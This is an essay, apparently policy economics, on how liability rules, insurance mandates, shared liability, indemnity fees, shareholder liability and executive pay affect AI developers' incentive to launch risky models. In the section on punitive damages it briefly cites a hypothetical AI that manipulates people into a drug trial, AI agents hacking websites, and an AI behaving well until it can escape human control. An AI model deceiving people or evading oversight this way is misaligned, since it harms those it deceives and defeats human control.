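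The details fit the theory well. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with weaker finances, which were the most likely to leave a bill unpaid. It also came from companies whose executives' pay rose when the share price became more volatile. Shareholders seem to have recognized the case's value to them, since shares of the parent companies with the most at stake rose by about 1 percent around the time of the oral arguments.

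Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued in 1990 that the threat of very large liabilities encourages companies to shift hazardous work to small firms with little to lose. In 2019, Judson Boomhower studied rules that require oil and gas producers in Texas to post a bond, which guarantees money for cleanup even if the producer goes bankrupt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats both studies as strong evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm, and cites Boomhower's as evidence that compulsory cover helps.

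The evidence on lenders is less consistent. Akey and Appel list several studies in which companies close to bankruptcy took bigger risks at their creditors' expense, and several others in which they did not. This inconsistency makes some sense if lenders are better than the public at protecting themselves.

The pollution study is relevant to AI because it shows that large companies with professional managers respond to a change in who pays. Many technology companies also keep parts of their business in subsidiaries, so the same legal protection could matter to them. But the increase in pollution was modest, at 5 to 9 percent. Most prevention continued, presumably because other laws and public opinion still gave companies reasons for it.

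AI risk is also very different from landfill pollution, which happens every year and which regulators measure chemical by chemical. Engineers can estimate how much pollution a new piece of equipment will prevent. An AI disaster might happen once or never, and nobody can say how much three more months of testing would reduce the risk. If anything, this uncertainty makes it easier for executives to persuade themselves that the testing isn't worth the money. But the percentages from chemical plants can't predict how much more risk an AI developer will take.

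The Texas and small-firm findings apply mainly to small companies that use AI models, rather than to the developers that train them. Training an advanced model costs billions of dollars, so a developer can't hand that job to a tiny company with no assets. But it could let small companies do risky things with the finished model, such as running it with few safeguards in a hospital or a power station. A start-up with $2 million in assets can lose no more than that in an accident that costs $200 million.

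### Would executives really choose this way?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout doubts that the main problem in AI is judgment-proofness, meaning developers' inability to pay for all the harm they cause. Trout expects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and thinks the race for market share matters more. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), put developers' inability to pay first among the reasons for making them buy insurance.

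The answer about Altman and Musk is probably right, but $20 billion is a small sum here. The paper uses it because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover. By that standard, the large technology companies were never judgment-proof. Anthropic plausibly was in 2025, but by the middle of 2026 it had more than enough cash to pay. Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm, since a company that could pay for a $20 billion accident might be nowhere near able to pay for a $20 trillion one.

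Another reason for optimism is that when a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of this loss can lead a company to take more care than society would want. It doesn't change the launch example, though, because the $1 trillion is what investors would pay for the company's future profits, so the example already counts their loss. The example also accounts for damage to the company's reputation, because it assumes that the company is worth nothing to its owners after a disaster.

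In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company that is more worried about running out of money than about lawsuits will take less care than the simple theory predicts. Suppose that delaying the launch brings a 5 percent chance that customers leave and the company fails. The owners' expected value from delay falls from $898 billion to about $853 billion, which makes launching even more attractive. Much of that drop is not a loss to society, because the customers have gone to another developer.

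An accident at one AI developer would damage the others too. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American power companies realized that they were "hostages of each other", because the public blamed the whole industry. But a developer deciding whether to launch doesn't bear its rivals' losses, so those losses give it no financial reason to wait.

### Sharing the danger

The objection that executives share the danger is strong when the disaster would kill everyone. In the example, launching would then add a 1.8 percent chance of death. Many people would turn down $1.64 billion at that risk, especially if they were already rich. Anyone who refuses values their life at more than $91 billion, which is not unreasonable.

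The objection that the executive might die too is much weaker for disasters that most people survive. The coronavirus killed more than a million Americans, or roughly 1 in 300. If the disaster in the example were about that deadly, launching would raise the executive's chance of dying by only about 1 in 17,000. To turn down the money for that reason alone, the executive would have to value their life at more than $27 trillion. Rich people can also protect themselves better than most, so the executive's risk would probably be even lower.

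Fear of dying could keep an executive from risking human extinction but do very little to prevent a pandemic-scale disaster. Liability fails in both cases because it stops growing once the company is bankrupt and, as Weil observes, nobody could sue after extinction.

Sharing the danger has not stopped people from building AI. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent. That doesn't mean he is careless, since a person could believe the risk of AI is high and still think the world is safer with their company among those developing it.

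### Motives other than money

The example assumes that the executive is completely selfish, but even a little concern for others would reverse the result. Launching gives the executive $1.64 billion and costs everyone else, including the other shareholders, a net $262 billion. An executive who cared about a dollar lost by someone else even 1 percent as much as a dollar of their own would choose to delay.

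This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that wealth alone will make executives reckless. But a decent executive also needs to get the probabilities right. Suppose the executive thinks the risks are a quarter of their true size, at 0.5 percent for a launch and 0.05 percent after a delay. The expected total is $900 billion for launching and $890 billion for delaying. An executive who cared about everyone equally would launch, sincerely believing it was best for humanity.

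Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, since people who see the dangers clearly tend to hold back or never enter the industry. Investors then reward the confident ones. Having $20 billion at stake may also make it easier to believe a reassuring safety report, although this would be very hard to prove in any particular case. Making the company pay for more of the harm wouldn't by itself correct a mistaken estimate of the risk.

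### When delay is dangerous

The example also assumes that waiting harms only the company, which could easily be wrong. A new model might help cure diseases, and its users would get much more out of it than they paid. If the delay cost the public more than $260 billion in lost benefits, launching would be the better choice for society as well.

Delay might also let a less careful rival take the lead. The $260 billion advantage of waiting disappears if waiting raises the chance of a $20 trillion disaster at another company by more than 1.3 percentage points. An increase that large seems possible. Musk, quoted by Friedman, has said that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realized that they were coming with or without him and decided, "I'd rather be a participant".

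Unlike the point about future profits, these objections can make launching the right choice for society. Limited liability then does no harm, because the owners wanted to launch anyway. But the argument about rivals works only if delay makes a careless rival more likely to cause a disaster, for instance by winning it the customers and money to build something more powerful. If the rival will release its current model on the same day regardless, waiting doesn't make that model more dangerous, and launching still adds a second source of risk.

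Nobody can measure that effect to within 1.3 percentage points. The people who have to guess it are usually executives whose shares will be worth more if they decide that waiting is too dangerous. The rival company's executives can make the same argument about them.

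## Proposals to put more money behind the harm

In the launch example, the owners make $81.8 billion more on average by launching now than by waiting, because a $20 trillion disaster can cost them no more than the company. Launching now also raises the chance of that disaster by 1.8 percentage points. Waiting would be better for them only if a disaster cost them more than another $4.5 trillion, which is $81.8 billion divided by 0.018. Lawyers and economists have suggested several ways to increase what owners stand to lose, and each can be compared with that $4.5 trillion.

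| Proposal | Who pays | When | How the cost reaches the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory insurance | The developer | Every year, before any harm | Lower profits and a lower share price |
| Shared residual liability | Rival developers | After a disaster that the company responsible can't pay for | Only through pressure from rivals |
| Government indemnity | The developer | Before each training run | Lower profits and a lower share price |
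| Punitive damages for near misses | The company responsible | After a small accident | A lower share price, if the executive still owns shares |
| Extended shareholder liability | Shareholders | After a disaster | Directly, in proportion to their shares |

### Mandatory insurance

A fair insurance premium equals the chance of a claim multiplied by the payout, with nothing added for the insurer's costs or profit. For the developer in the example, each $1 billion of cover costs $20 million if it launches now and $2 million if it waits. The company has to pay the premium up front, even though the disaster will probably never happen. The law would have to make the insurance compulsory, because owners gain nothing by insuring against a bill they would never have to pay.

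Suppose the insurance pays victims once the company's own assets have run out, and the owners pay the premium.

| Cover, in billions of dollars | Premium if they launch | Premium if they delay | Owners' gain from launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 81.8 |
| 16 (US nuclear liability pool) | 0.32 | 0.03 | 81.5 |
| 20 (most that commercial insurers would cover) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 81.4 |
| 1,100 (surplus of all US property and casualty insurers) | 22 | 2.2 | 62 |
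| 4,544 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 0 |

The owners would choose to delay only if the cover exceeded about $4.5 trillion. (If the company paid the premium out of its own assets, the figure would be about $4.6 trillion, because in a disaster the owners would have lost some of that money anyway.)

Nobody can offer insurance on that scale. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear site carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident cost more than that, the operators of every reactor in the country would have to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the cover needed in the example is about 280 times that. Even insurers' surplus, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts at $1.1 trillion, would not be enough, and they need that money to back the policies they have already sold on houses and cars.

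An executive who owns 2 percent of the shares bears 2 percent of the premium. With $20 billion of cover, launching would cost that executive about $7 million in extra premiums, compared with an expected gain of $1.64 billion.

So insurance can't supply the missing money for a disaster this large, but it could still improve the decision. The insurer sets the premium using its own estimate of the risk, so an executive who believes the danger is a quarter of its true size still has to pay the insurer's price. Managers also tend to neglect very rare accidents, because they hold their posts for only a few years and investors judge them every quarter. A premium that doubles this year would affect them while they are still in the job, even if the accident itself might not happen until after they leave.

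All of this depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. If the insurer charges by the number of users, the developer has a reason to grow more slowly but gets no discount for three more months of testing.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance brings moral hazard of its own, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how hard the insurer works to prevent claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers have the most to add when accidents are rare and severe and the victims are not customers. (Trout, the author, works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the research.)

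The type of insurer matters too. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have a good record of preventing losses, as do insurers that specialize in one industry. An insurer with many competitors has less reason to pay for safety research, because its rivals can use the results to offer the same customers a lower price.

If companies are liable only for negligence, courts judge them against the industry's standard precautions. A single specialized insurer that covers the whole industry can then reduce its claims by keeping those standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability.

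Nuclear power is the best example in favor of this kind of insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants, and it charges more to insure plants that score badly. A 1981 study calculated from the pool's premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. By 1992 there had been enough accidents to compare the two estimates, and the insurers' was closer to the actual rate.

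The insurers had less at stake than this suggests, because their policy limits were far below the cost of the worst accidents. Nuclear plants also change slowly, whereas developers release new AI models every few months. Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought about. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price per dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

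The nuclear industry also provides the clearest example of pressure on executives personally. Plant operators that belong to the industry's own insurance mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute went to the utility's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs. An executive with billions of dollars in shares might fear losing their job more than paying an extra $7 million in premiums.

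### Insurers are excluding AI

Left to themselves, insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, has written three exclusions for general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. The number of filings doesn't measure how many businesses have lost cover.

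Most of the businesses that buy these policies use AI rather than develop it. But if a small clinic's insurer excludes AI and the clinic can't pay for the harm its AI system causes, the patients may have nobody to collect from unless they can prove a case against the developer.

Specialized AI insurance is growing, but the policies are small and have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose behavior the buyer can't explain, which could rule out most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, says that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

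Anthropic has warned investors that it may be unable to buy some kinds of AI insurance on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A legal mandate would create demand for insurance, but Trout expects a badly designed one to achieve little. If the law required thousands of companies to carry $100 million of coverage and allowed exclusions, insurers would leave out catastrophes. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have no reason to contradict their parent companies about the risk.

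Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, with limits of at least $2 billion and no exclusions for the worst disasters, and would ban them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Above $500 million, the market would probably fail. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if the developers didn't form one.

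The mandate would achieve more through inspection than through money, since $2 billion of cover would hardly change the owners' calculation. In an earlier paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout accepts a limit on liability, partly to keep premiums affordable, and suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. In the launch example, though, the public needs the developer to do less, because the safer choice is to hold back the model. Even with $200 billion of cover, launching would add only $3.6 billion to the premium, and the owners would still launch.

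### Shared residual liability

Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, its rivals should have to cover the rest. The other large developers together have far more money than AI insurers can offer. Each rival's share would depend on how risky its own business is, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor, and it resembles the second layer of nuclear cover.

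The owners who launch can still lose only their own company, so the rule doesn't directly change their choice. Friedman relies on rivals to pressure them. Suppose the rivals are together worth $8 trillion and would have to pay all of it after a disaster. The launch would then cost them, on average, 1.8 percent of that, or $144 billion. They could offer the company $100 billion to wait, and both sides would be better off. Such a deal makes sense whenever the rivals have more than $4.5 trillion at stake, so Friedman's proposal is one of the few that might reach the threshold with private money.

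Friedman has less dramatic arrangements in mind, such as shared safety tools, outside audits and a mutual insurance fund. A developer that invents a better way to control AI systems currently has little reason to give it away. If it had to help pay for its rivals' disasters, it would want those rivals to use the method too.

But rivals profit when a competitor delays, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger of its model, and the competitor has a reason not to let them examine it. A deal between competitors to hold back a product could also break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption for safety agreements. Developers could abuse such an exemption by agreeing to go slowly where it suited their profits and claiming they did so for safety.

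The threat may not be believable either. After a disaster, a government would have to bankrupt several healthy companies for something another company did, when their share prices had already collapsed, and it would be tempted to let them off. Another weakness is that the proposal measures riskiness by computing power and revenue. Extra testing changes neither, so the most careful developer could owe as much as the most careless one.

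Friedman responds to the charge that sharing the cost encourages carelessness by saying that rivals would pay only after the company responsible had run out of money. He would consider exceptions, though, for instance to save a company close to a safety breakthrough. An exception would make the gamble of launching more attractive. If the company lost only half its value in a disaster, the owners' gain from launching would rise from $81.8 billion to $90.9 billion. Friedman suggests that the rescued company might have to repay its rivals over time, which would offset part of that increase.

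### Government indemnity with risk-priced fees

A government could promise to cover harm that nobody else can cover, and charge developers for the promise. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory program in which any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would pay a fee for each training run. The fee could affect the developer's decision even if the government did not hold trillions of dollars in reserve. The government would pay nothing after a disaster that killed everyone, so the fee for that risk would work only as a tax.

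In the launch example, a fee for all the harm the company couldn't pay for would be $380 billion if it launched and $38 billion if it waited. The owners would then be left with an average of $600 billion from launching and $860 billion from waiting, the same as for society as a whole. In theory, this proposal matches private and public interests more closely than any other here. The fee for launching would be more than Anthropic's $237 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a company in that position would have to raise more money or wait.

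The government would need to know the risk to set the fee, and Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the experts predicted. For example, if 30 percent of experts put the risk above 1 percent, but the experts predicted on average that only 20 percent would, everyone who gave that answer gets a bonus. If most experts answer honestly, the rest should score highest by doing the same. Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee.

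The method rewards experts for honest answers, so if they share a mistake, they still collect their bonuses and the fee is wrong. Their opinions also vary widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent, while a tenth of the experts put it at 25 percent or more. Every developer would lobby for the lower figure because hundreds of billions of dollars would depend on the answer.

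Trout's fee also comes too early to affect the choice in the launch example. It depends on computing power, and the developer pays it when training the model, before the executive decides whether to release it. Further testing earns no refund. The fee could discourage a company from training a dangerous model, but to influence the release date, the government would have to charge at release and give a discount for additional testing.

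Earlier indemnity programs had a similar problem. The government once charged nuclear operators a fee based on each plant's maximum power output, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with the same reactor. Trout would at least spend such fees on safety research. The government would add to whatever developers contribute, and would add more for projects that attract many contributors.

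### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe, while they still have money. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been far worse, the company responsible would owe compensation for the harm and punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's hypothetical example, an AI system recruiting for a risky drug trial can't find enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. They sue over their injuries, but the court also considers what a system that deceives people this way might have done elsewhere.

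The damages needed to persuade the owners to wait depend on how common these near misses are. Suppose launching early raises the number of near misses in the same proportion as the risk of catastrophe. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, damages of about $4.5 billion each would be enough. If there are only 10, they would have to be about $450 billion each, almost twice the $237 billion that Anthropic had available.

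The small accidents listed by Hindustan Times include AI agents that hacked into websites and one that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders. But the most dangerous system might give no warning. Weil recognizes that an AI system could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, leaving no near miss to punish. He suggests that if warnings are rare, society may need a regulator that approves models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

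Trout has several objections to the plan, including that courts would have to guess the size of the hidden risk and that companies might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety. The plan might also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. To support a $4.5 billion award under that guideline, a near miss would have to do about $500 million of actual damage, far more than a drug trial that injured a dozen people would do.

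The damages would cost executives money by lowering the share price, so anyone who had already sold their shares would avoid the loss. But a near miss is likely to come to light sooner than a catastrophe, so more of the people who approved the model would probably still own shares.

### Making shareholders pay more

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), by Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, proposed changing limited liability so that shareholders would have to cover the shortfall when a company harms outsiders and can't pay. Lenders and suppliers, who can negotiate their own protection, would get no new rights. Each shareholder would pay in proportion to their holding, so someone with 1 percent of the shares would owe 1 percent of the shortfall, even if the other owners couldn't pay their part.

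Shareholders might sell as soon as they saw trouble coming. The proposal would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers first realized that claims were very likely, whichever came first. An executive who learned of a disaster and quickly sold would still be liable, but one who had sold before anyone discovered the harm would not.

The idea has a precedent in California, which until 1931 made shareholders liable for a company's debts in proportion to their holdings. Companies there still found investors.

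The best evidence on whether extra liability makes owners more careful comes from American banks. Until the 1930s, shareholders in most of them faced double liability. If the bank failed, they lost their investment and could also owe up to the face value of their shares. In *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001), Richard Grossman compared states with and without the rule and found that banks under double liability took less risk in ordinary times, but that the benefit did not last through severe financial distress.

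In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter, Arthur Korteweg and Peter Koudijs reached a more favorable result for the Great Depression. They compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states and found that banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability got into distress 29 percent more often. They used national banks, which faced the same rules everywhere, to check that the difference did not simply reflect local economic conditions.

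Haelim Anderson, Daniel Barth and Dong Beom Choi, however, found no sign that double liability had reduced risk at banks in New York and New Jersey before the Depression, possibly because depositors who felt safer watched their banks less closely. That loss of scrutiny would matter less in an AI disaster, because most of the victims would not have been watching the developer anyway.

These studies are about financial collapse, and the banks were mostly small and local. Their shareholders could often afford the extra bill, which was about as large as their original investment. Double liability would not be enough in the launch example, because the owners would still gain about $64 billion by launching even if they had to pay the company's full value a second time. The old rule also based liability on par value, which modern American companies often set at a tiny fraction of a cent, so copying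 it exactly would achieve almost nothing.

Unlimited liability would have a much greater effect on founders. After the disaster in the example, the company would be $19 trillion short, and a founder with 3.2 percent of the shares, like each of Anthropic's, would owe $608 billion. Nobody could pay that, so the victims would collect very little of it, but the founder would lose everything else they owned, including any money from earlier share sales. That could change the decision of someone whose savings outside the company put them well above the earlier $60 million threshold.

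Founders could respond by moving money into trusts or giving it to relatives years in advance. The rule also bases what people owe on ownership rather than control. The founders' company that holds 50.1 percent of Anthropic's votes has no claim on profits, so those votes would not increase what the founders owe. Sam Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he would owe nothing regardless of the decisions he made.

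The results could be absurd for index funds, which buy shares in every large company. Suppose a teacher has $100,000 in a fund with 1.5 percent of its money in the developer. She owns $1,500 of the developer's shares, probably without knowing it, and had no say in the launch. If the law treated savers as the owners, she would owe $19 for every dollar of shares, or $28,500.

Supporters of the proposal could reply that the share price would change long before the executive got a bill. If the company launches early, at a 2 percent risk, the extra liability costs an average of 38 cents for each dollar of shares, compared with about 4 cents if it waits. Investors who understood this would mark down the shares as soon as the company announced an early launch. The executive would lose money immediately, much as she would by paying an insurance premium.

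That works only if the investors who set the share price expect to pay for the harm. Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that shares would end up with investors whom courts can't reach, such as foreign funds or shell companies with no other assets. They could ignore the liability and pay close to the old price, so the executive would have little to fear from the market. The index funds they replaced would have been better owners for the public, because a fund that owns thousands of other companies loses heavily when a disaster damages the whole economy and so already has a reason to want the developer to wait.

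## How pay affects risk-taking, and how it could be redesigned

Making owners pay for more of the harm would take new laws or trillions of dollars. A company's board can change executive pay without either, so that is a tempting place to start.

Options encourage risk-taking because their holders gain from a wide spread of outcomes. Ben, the chemist at Ana's company, has the right to buy 10,000 shares at $1 each. Suppose one business plan is certain to raise the share price to $1.50, while another has an equal chance of raising it to $3 or reducing it to zero. The shares are worth $1.50 on average under both plans, so a shareholder who doesn't mind risk has no reason to prefer either. Ben makes $5,000 from the safe plan and an average of $10,000 from the risky one, because he can leave the options unused if the shares become worthless. The effect is strongest for new options, because those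 that have already gained a lot work almost like shares.

Letting executives sell shares early encourages risk-taking even if they hold no options. Suppose Ana can raise this year's profit by skipping maintenance, which adds a small chance of an explosion in a later year. Investors see the profit but not the maintenance schedule, so the share price goes up. If Ana sells half her shares now, she keeps the gain on those shares even if the factory later explodes.

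### Options and product recalls

The best evidence that pay affects public safety comes from the food and medical device industries. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) studied companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that those whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options had more product safety problems.

The researchers followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011, according to a university press release, *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015). They measured the share of each executive's pay that came from options over two years, then checked whether the company recalled a product the following year. According to the NC State ERM Initiative's summary, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, they counted only Class 1 and Class 2 recalls, which leaves out the least serious kind.

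According to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25 percent to 75 percent of a chief executive's pay increased the probability of a recall by 35 percent. If that is a relative increase, a company with a 10 percent chance of a recall would have a 13.5 percent chance after the change. This is a noticeable increase for a very large change in pay.

The study can't fully separate the effect of options from the effect of the companies that grant them. A board that wants to launch many new products might give its chief executive more options for that reason, and new products may be more likely to go wrong. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a careful company might recall a product that a careless one would leave on the shelves.

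The link was weaker for long-serving executives, and Gilroy quotes the study's lead author, Adam Wowak, as saying that founders were "more or less immune". The researchers suggest that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. That is mildly reassuring about AI developers still run by their founders, but a founder who wants to protect the company may still put the public at risk to keep up with rivals. Founders' huge holdings of ordinary shares also create different incentives from the options in the study.

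### What bankers took out and what they lost

The evidence on financial collapse comes mainly from the 2008 crisis. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann added up what the top five executives at each of two investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, received between 2000 and 2008. JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns in an emergency sale in March 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt that September.

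The executives had been collecting bonuses and selling shares for years before their banks failed, although many commentators thought they had been ruined along with the banks. The shares that Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, still held had been worth $931 million at their peak and were worthless after the bankruptcy.

| Top five executives, in millions of 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
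|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Shares left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who held their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. The executives repaid none of the bonuses they had received for record profits, even though those profits were gone.

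Results differed widely among the five Bear Stearns executives included in the totals. James Cayne, chief executive for most of the period, started with shares worth $360 million and received $388 million, so nine years of bonuses and share sales barely made up for his losses. His four colleagues started with shares worth $438 million and received almost $1.1 billion between them.

The executives would have been far richer if their banks had survived, so a net gain doesn't mean that they wanted to gamble. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, since they would otherwise have sold everything. They argue that the executives had a reason to improve short-term results even if this raised the chance of a disaster at some unknown later date. They do not claim to have proved that anyone acted on that reason.

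Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 large American banks and reached a more skeptical conclusion about pay. They calculated how much each chief executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1 percent, based on holdings at the end of 2006, and the median was about $500,000. If a bigger stake makes executives more careful, the banks whose leaders had the most to lose should have done better in the crisis.

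Banks whose chief executives held stakes worth more in dollars had lower share returns between July 2007 and December 2008. A stake worth about 4.7 times as much went with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. The percentage of the bank that a chief executive owned had no reliable link to returns, and neither did options or cash bonuses once Fahlenbrach and Stulz accounted for other differences between the banks.

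The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, although the median loss was about $5 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales in 2007 and 2008, and a search found no reported hedges against a fall in the share price. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that executives with large stakes took risks that looked good for shareholders but turned out badly.

Both findings can be true, because a chief executive can take hundreds of millions of dollars out of a company over several years and still have most of their fortune in it when it fails. Cayne and Fuld appear in both studies, and had the two largest stakes in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, at $1.06 billion and $912 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for sales from 2007 onward, but Fuld had made his largest sales earlier, with net proceeds of $99 million in 2005 and $109 million in 2006.

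Bhagat and Bolton (2011) observe that governments restricted bankers' pay after the crisis because they believed it had encouraged excessive risk-taking. Records of share sales can't show whether that belief was correct.

Even a chief executive whose interests perfectly matched those of shareholders could take risks that harm everyone else. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite earlier research suggesting that banks may take more risk when executive pay closely follows the share price, partly because deposit insurance covers some of the losses. Limited liability gives an AI developer's shareholders a similar reason to favor risk, so in the launch example, an executive acting in their interests would launch.

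### Longer holding periods

Bear Stearns and Lehman already made their executives wait five years before selling most share awards. This made little difference to long-serving executives, because another batch of shares became free to sell every year and they regularly sold old shares as they received new ones. Lehman also granted options that its executives could usually exercise within about a year, because the share price had risen enough to allow this.

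A holding period works better if it lasts until the executive leaves, but it would have to continue for some years afterward to keep an executive who sensed trouble from resigning in order to sell. Bebchuk and colleagues quote Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who proposed in 2009 that senior executives keep most of their shares at least until they retire.

Even a rule that blocked every early share sale would change the launch decision very little. Suppose an executive owns 2 percent of the developer and can sell every share before anyone learns whether the model is dangerous. Those shares are worth $20 billion if the developer launches and $18 billion if it waits, so the executive gains $2 billion by launching. If the executive can't sell any shares early, the average gain from launching is still $1.64 billion.

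So in this example, a complete ban on early sales removes less than a fifth of the executive's incentive to launch. The ban makes the executive gain or lose along with the other shareholders, but they also want to launch.

The ban has more effect on someone who is afraid of being ruined. Under the earlier assumption about how people value money, an executive with less than about $60 million outside the company would choose to wait. A holding rule that began when the company was founded could keep an executive below that amount for many years. It is too late for such a rule to do this for Anthropic's founders, who have already sold about $280 million of shares each. The rule would also make some executives avoid risks worth taking, since people with all their wealth in one company have good reason to avoid any gamble.

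Deferred bonuses have similar effects. The company announces a bonus now, pays it over several years, and cancels the unpaid part if the results are bad. This is easier than asking for the money back, but the executive can lose only what hasn't been paid yet.

### Debt-like pay and profit caps

A company could also pay its executives more like lenders. In *Inside Debt* (2011), Alex Edmans and Qi Liu argue that some executives should hold part of their pay as debt, such as an unsecured pension owed by the company. The pension would not grow if the company tripled in value, and in bankruptcy the executive would have to claim it alongside the company's other unsecured creditors.

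Edmans and Liu point out that such a pension gives the executive a reason to care about how much creditors recover, as well as whether the company fails. Shares give no reason to care about creditors' recovery, because they are usually worth nothing in bankruptcy. In the launch example, victims and other unsecured creditors would recover about 5 cents on the dollar after a $20 trillion disaster and about 50 cents after a $2 trillion one. An executive with a $1 billion pension would therefore keep about $500 million after the smaller disaster but only $50 million after the larger one.

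That pension would not be enough to make a founder wait, though. Launching raises the chance of losing $950 million of it by 1.8 percentage points, an average loss of $17 million, while the founder's 2 percent stake gains $1.64 billion. The pension would have to be about $96 billion to cancel out that gain.

Debt-like pay is more promising for hired managers, because its effect depends on the ratio of pension to shares. A manager with $1 million of shares and a $5 million pension would narrowly prefer to wait. But people paid mostly this way gain little from success, so they might keep delaying a safe and useful model. The pension must also be at risk, which it isn't if the manager can withdraw it as soon as trouble appears.

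A cap on profits can change even a founder's choice. Suppose the founder's 2 percent stake can never be worth more than $18 billion, its value if the company waits and succeeds. The stake is then worth an average of $17.64 billion if the company launches and $17.96 billion if it waits, so waiting leaves the founder about $320 million better off on average.

However, the cap has to be set at the right level. Above about $18.3 billion, the founder would again prefer to launch. Nobody could calculate the right figure in advance for a real company, and it would change with every new model. OpenAI used to cap the returns of its investors and employees, but its first investors could still earn up to 100 times their money, so they had a lot to gain.

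Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that profit caps do much to restrain a developer's owners. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a new system or to win customers for their other products, and a cap on their shares doesn't limit those benefits. An executive could likewise earn money through a supplier. Weiss also warns that a cap could make owners reluctant to give up money today for larger gains later. If a safety program would cost them money now and add value only after they had reached the cap, they would have no financial reason to support it. And without the chance of a huge payout, talented people might join another developer.

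### Clawbacks

A clawback requires someone to return pay they have already received if a stated event occurs. In American law, that event is a correction to the company's accounts.

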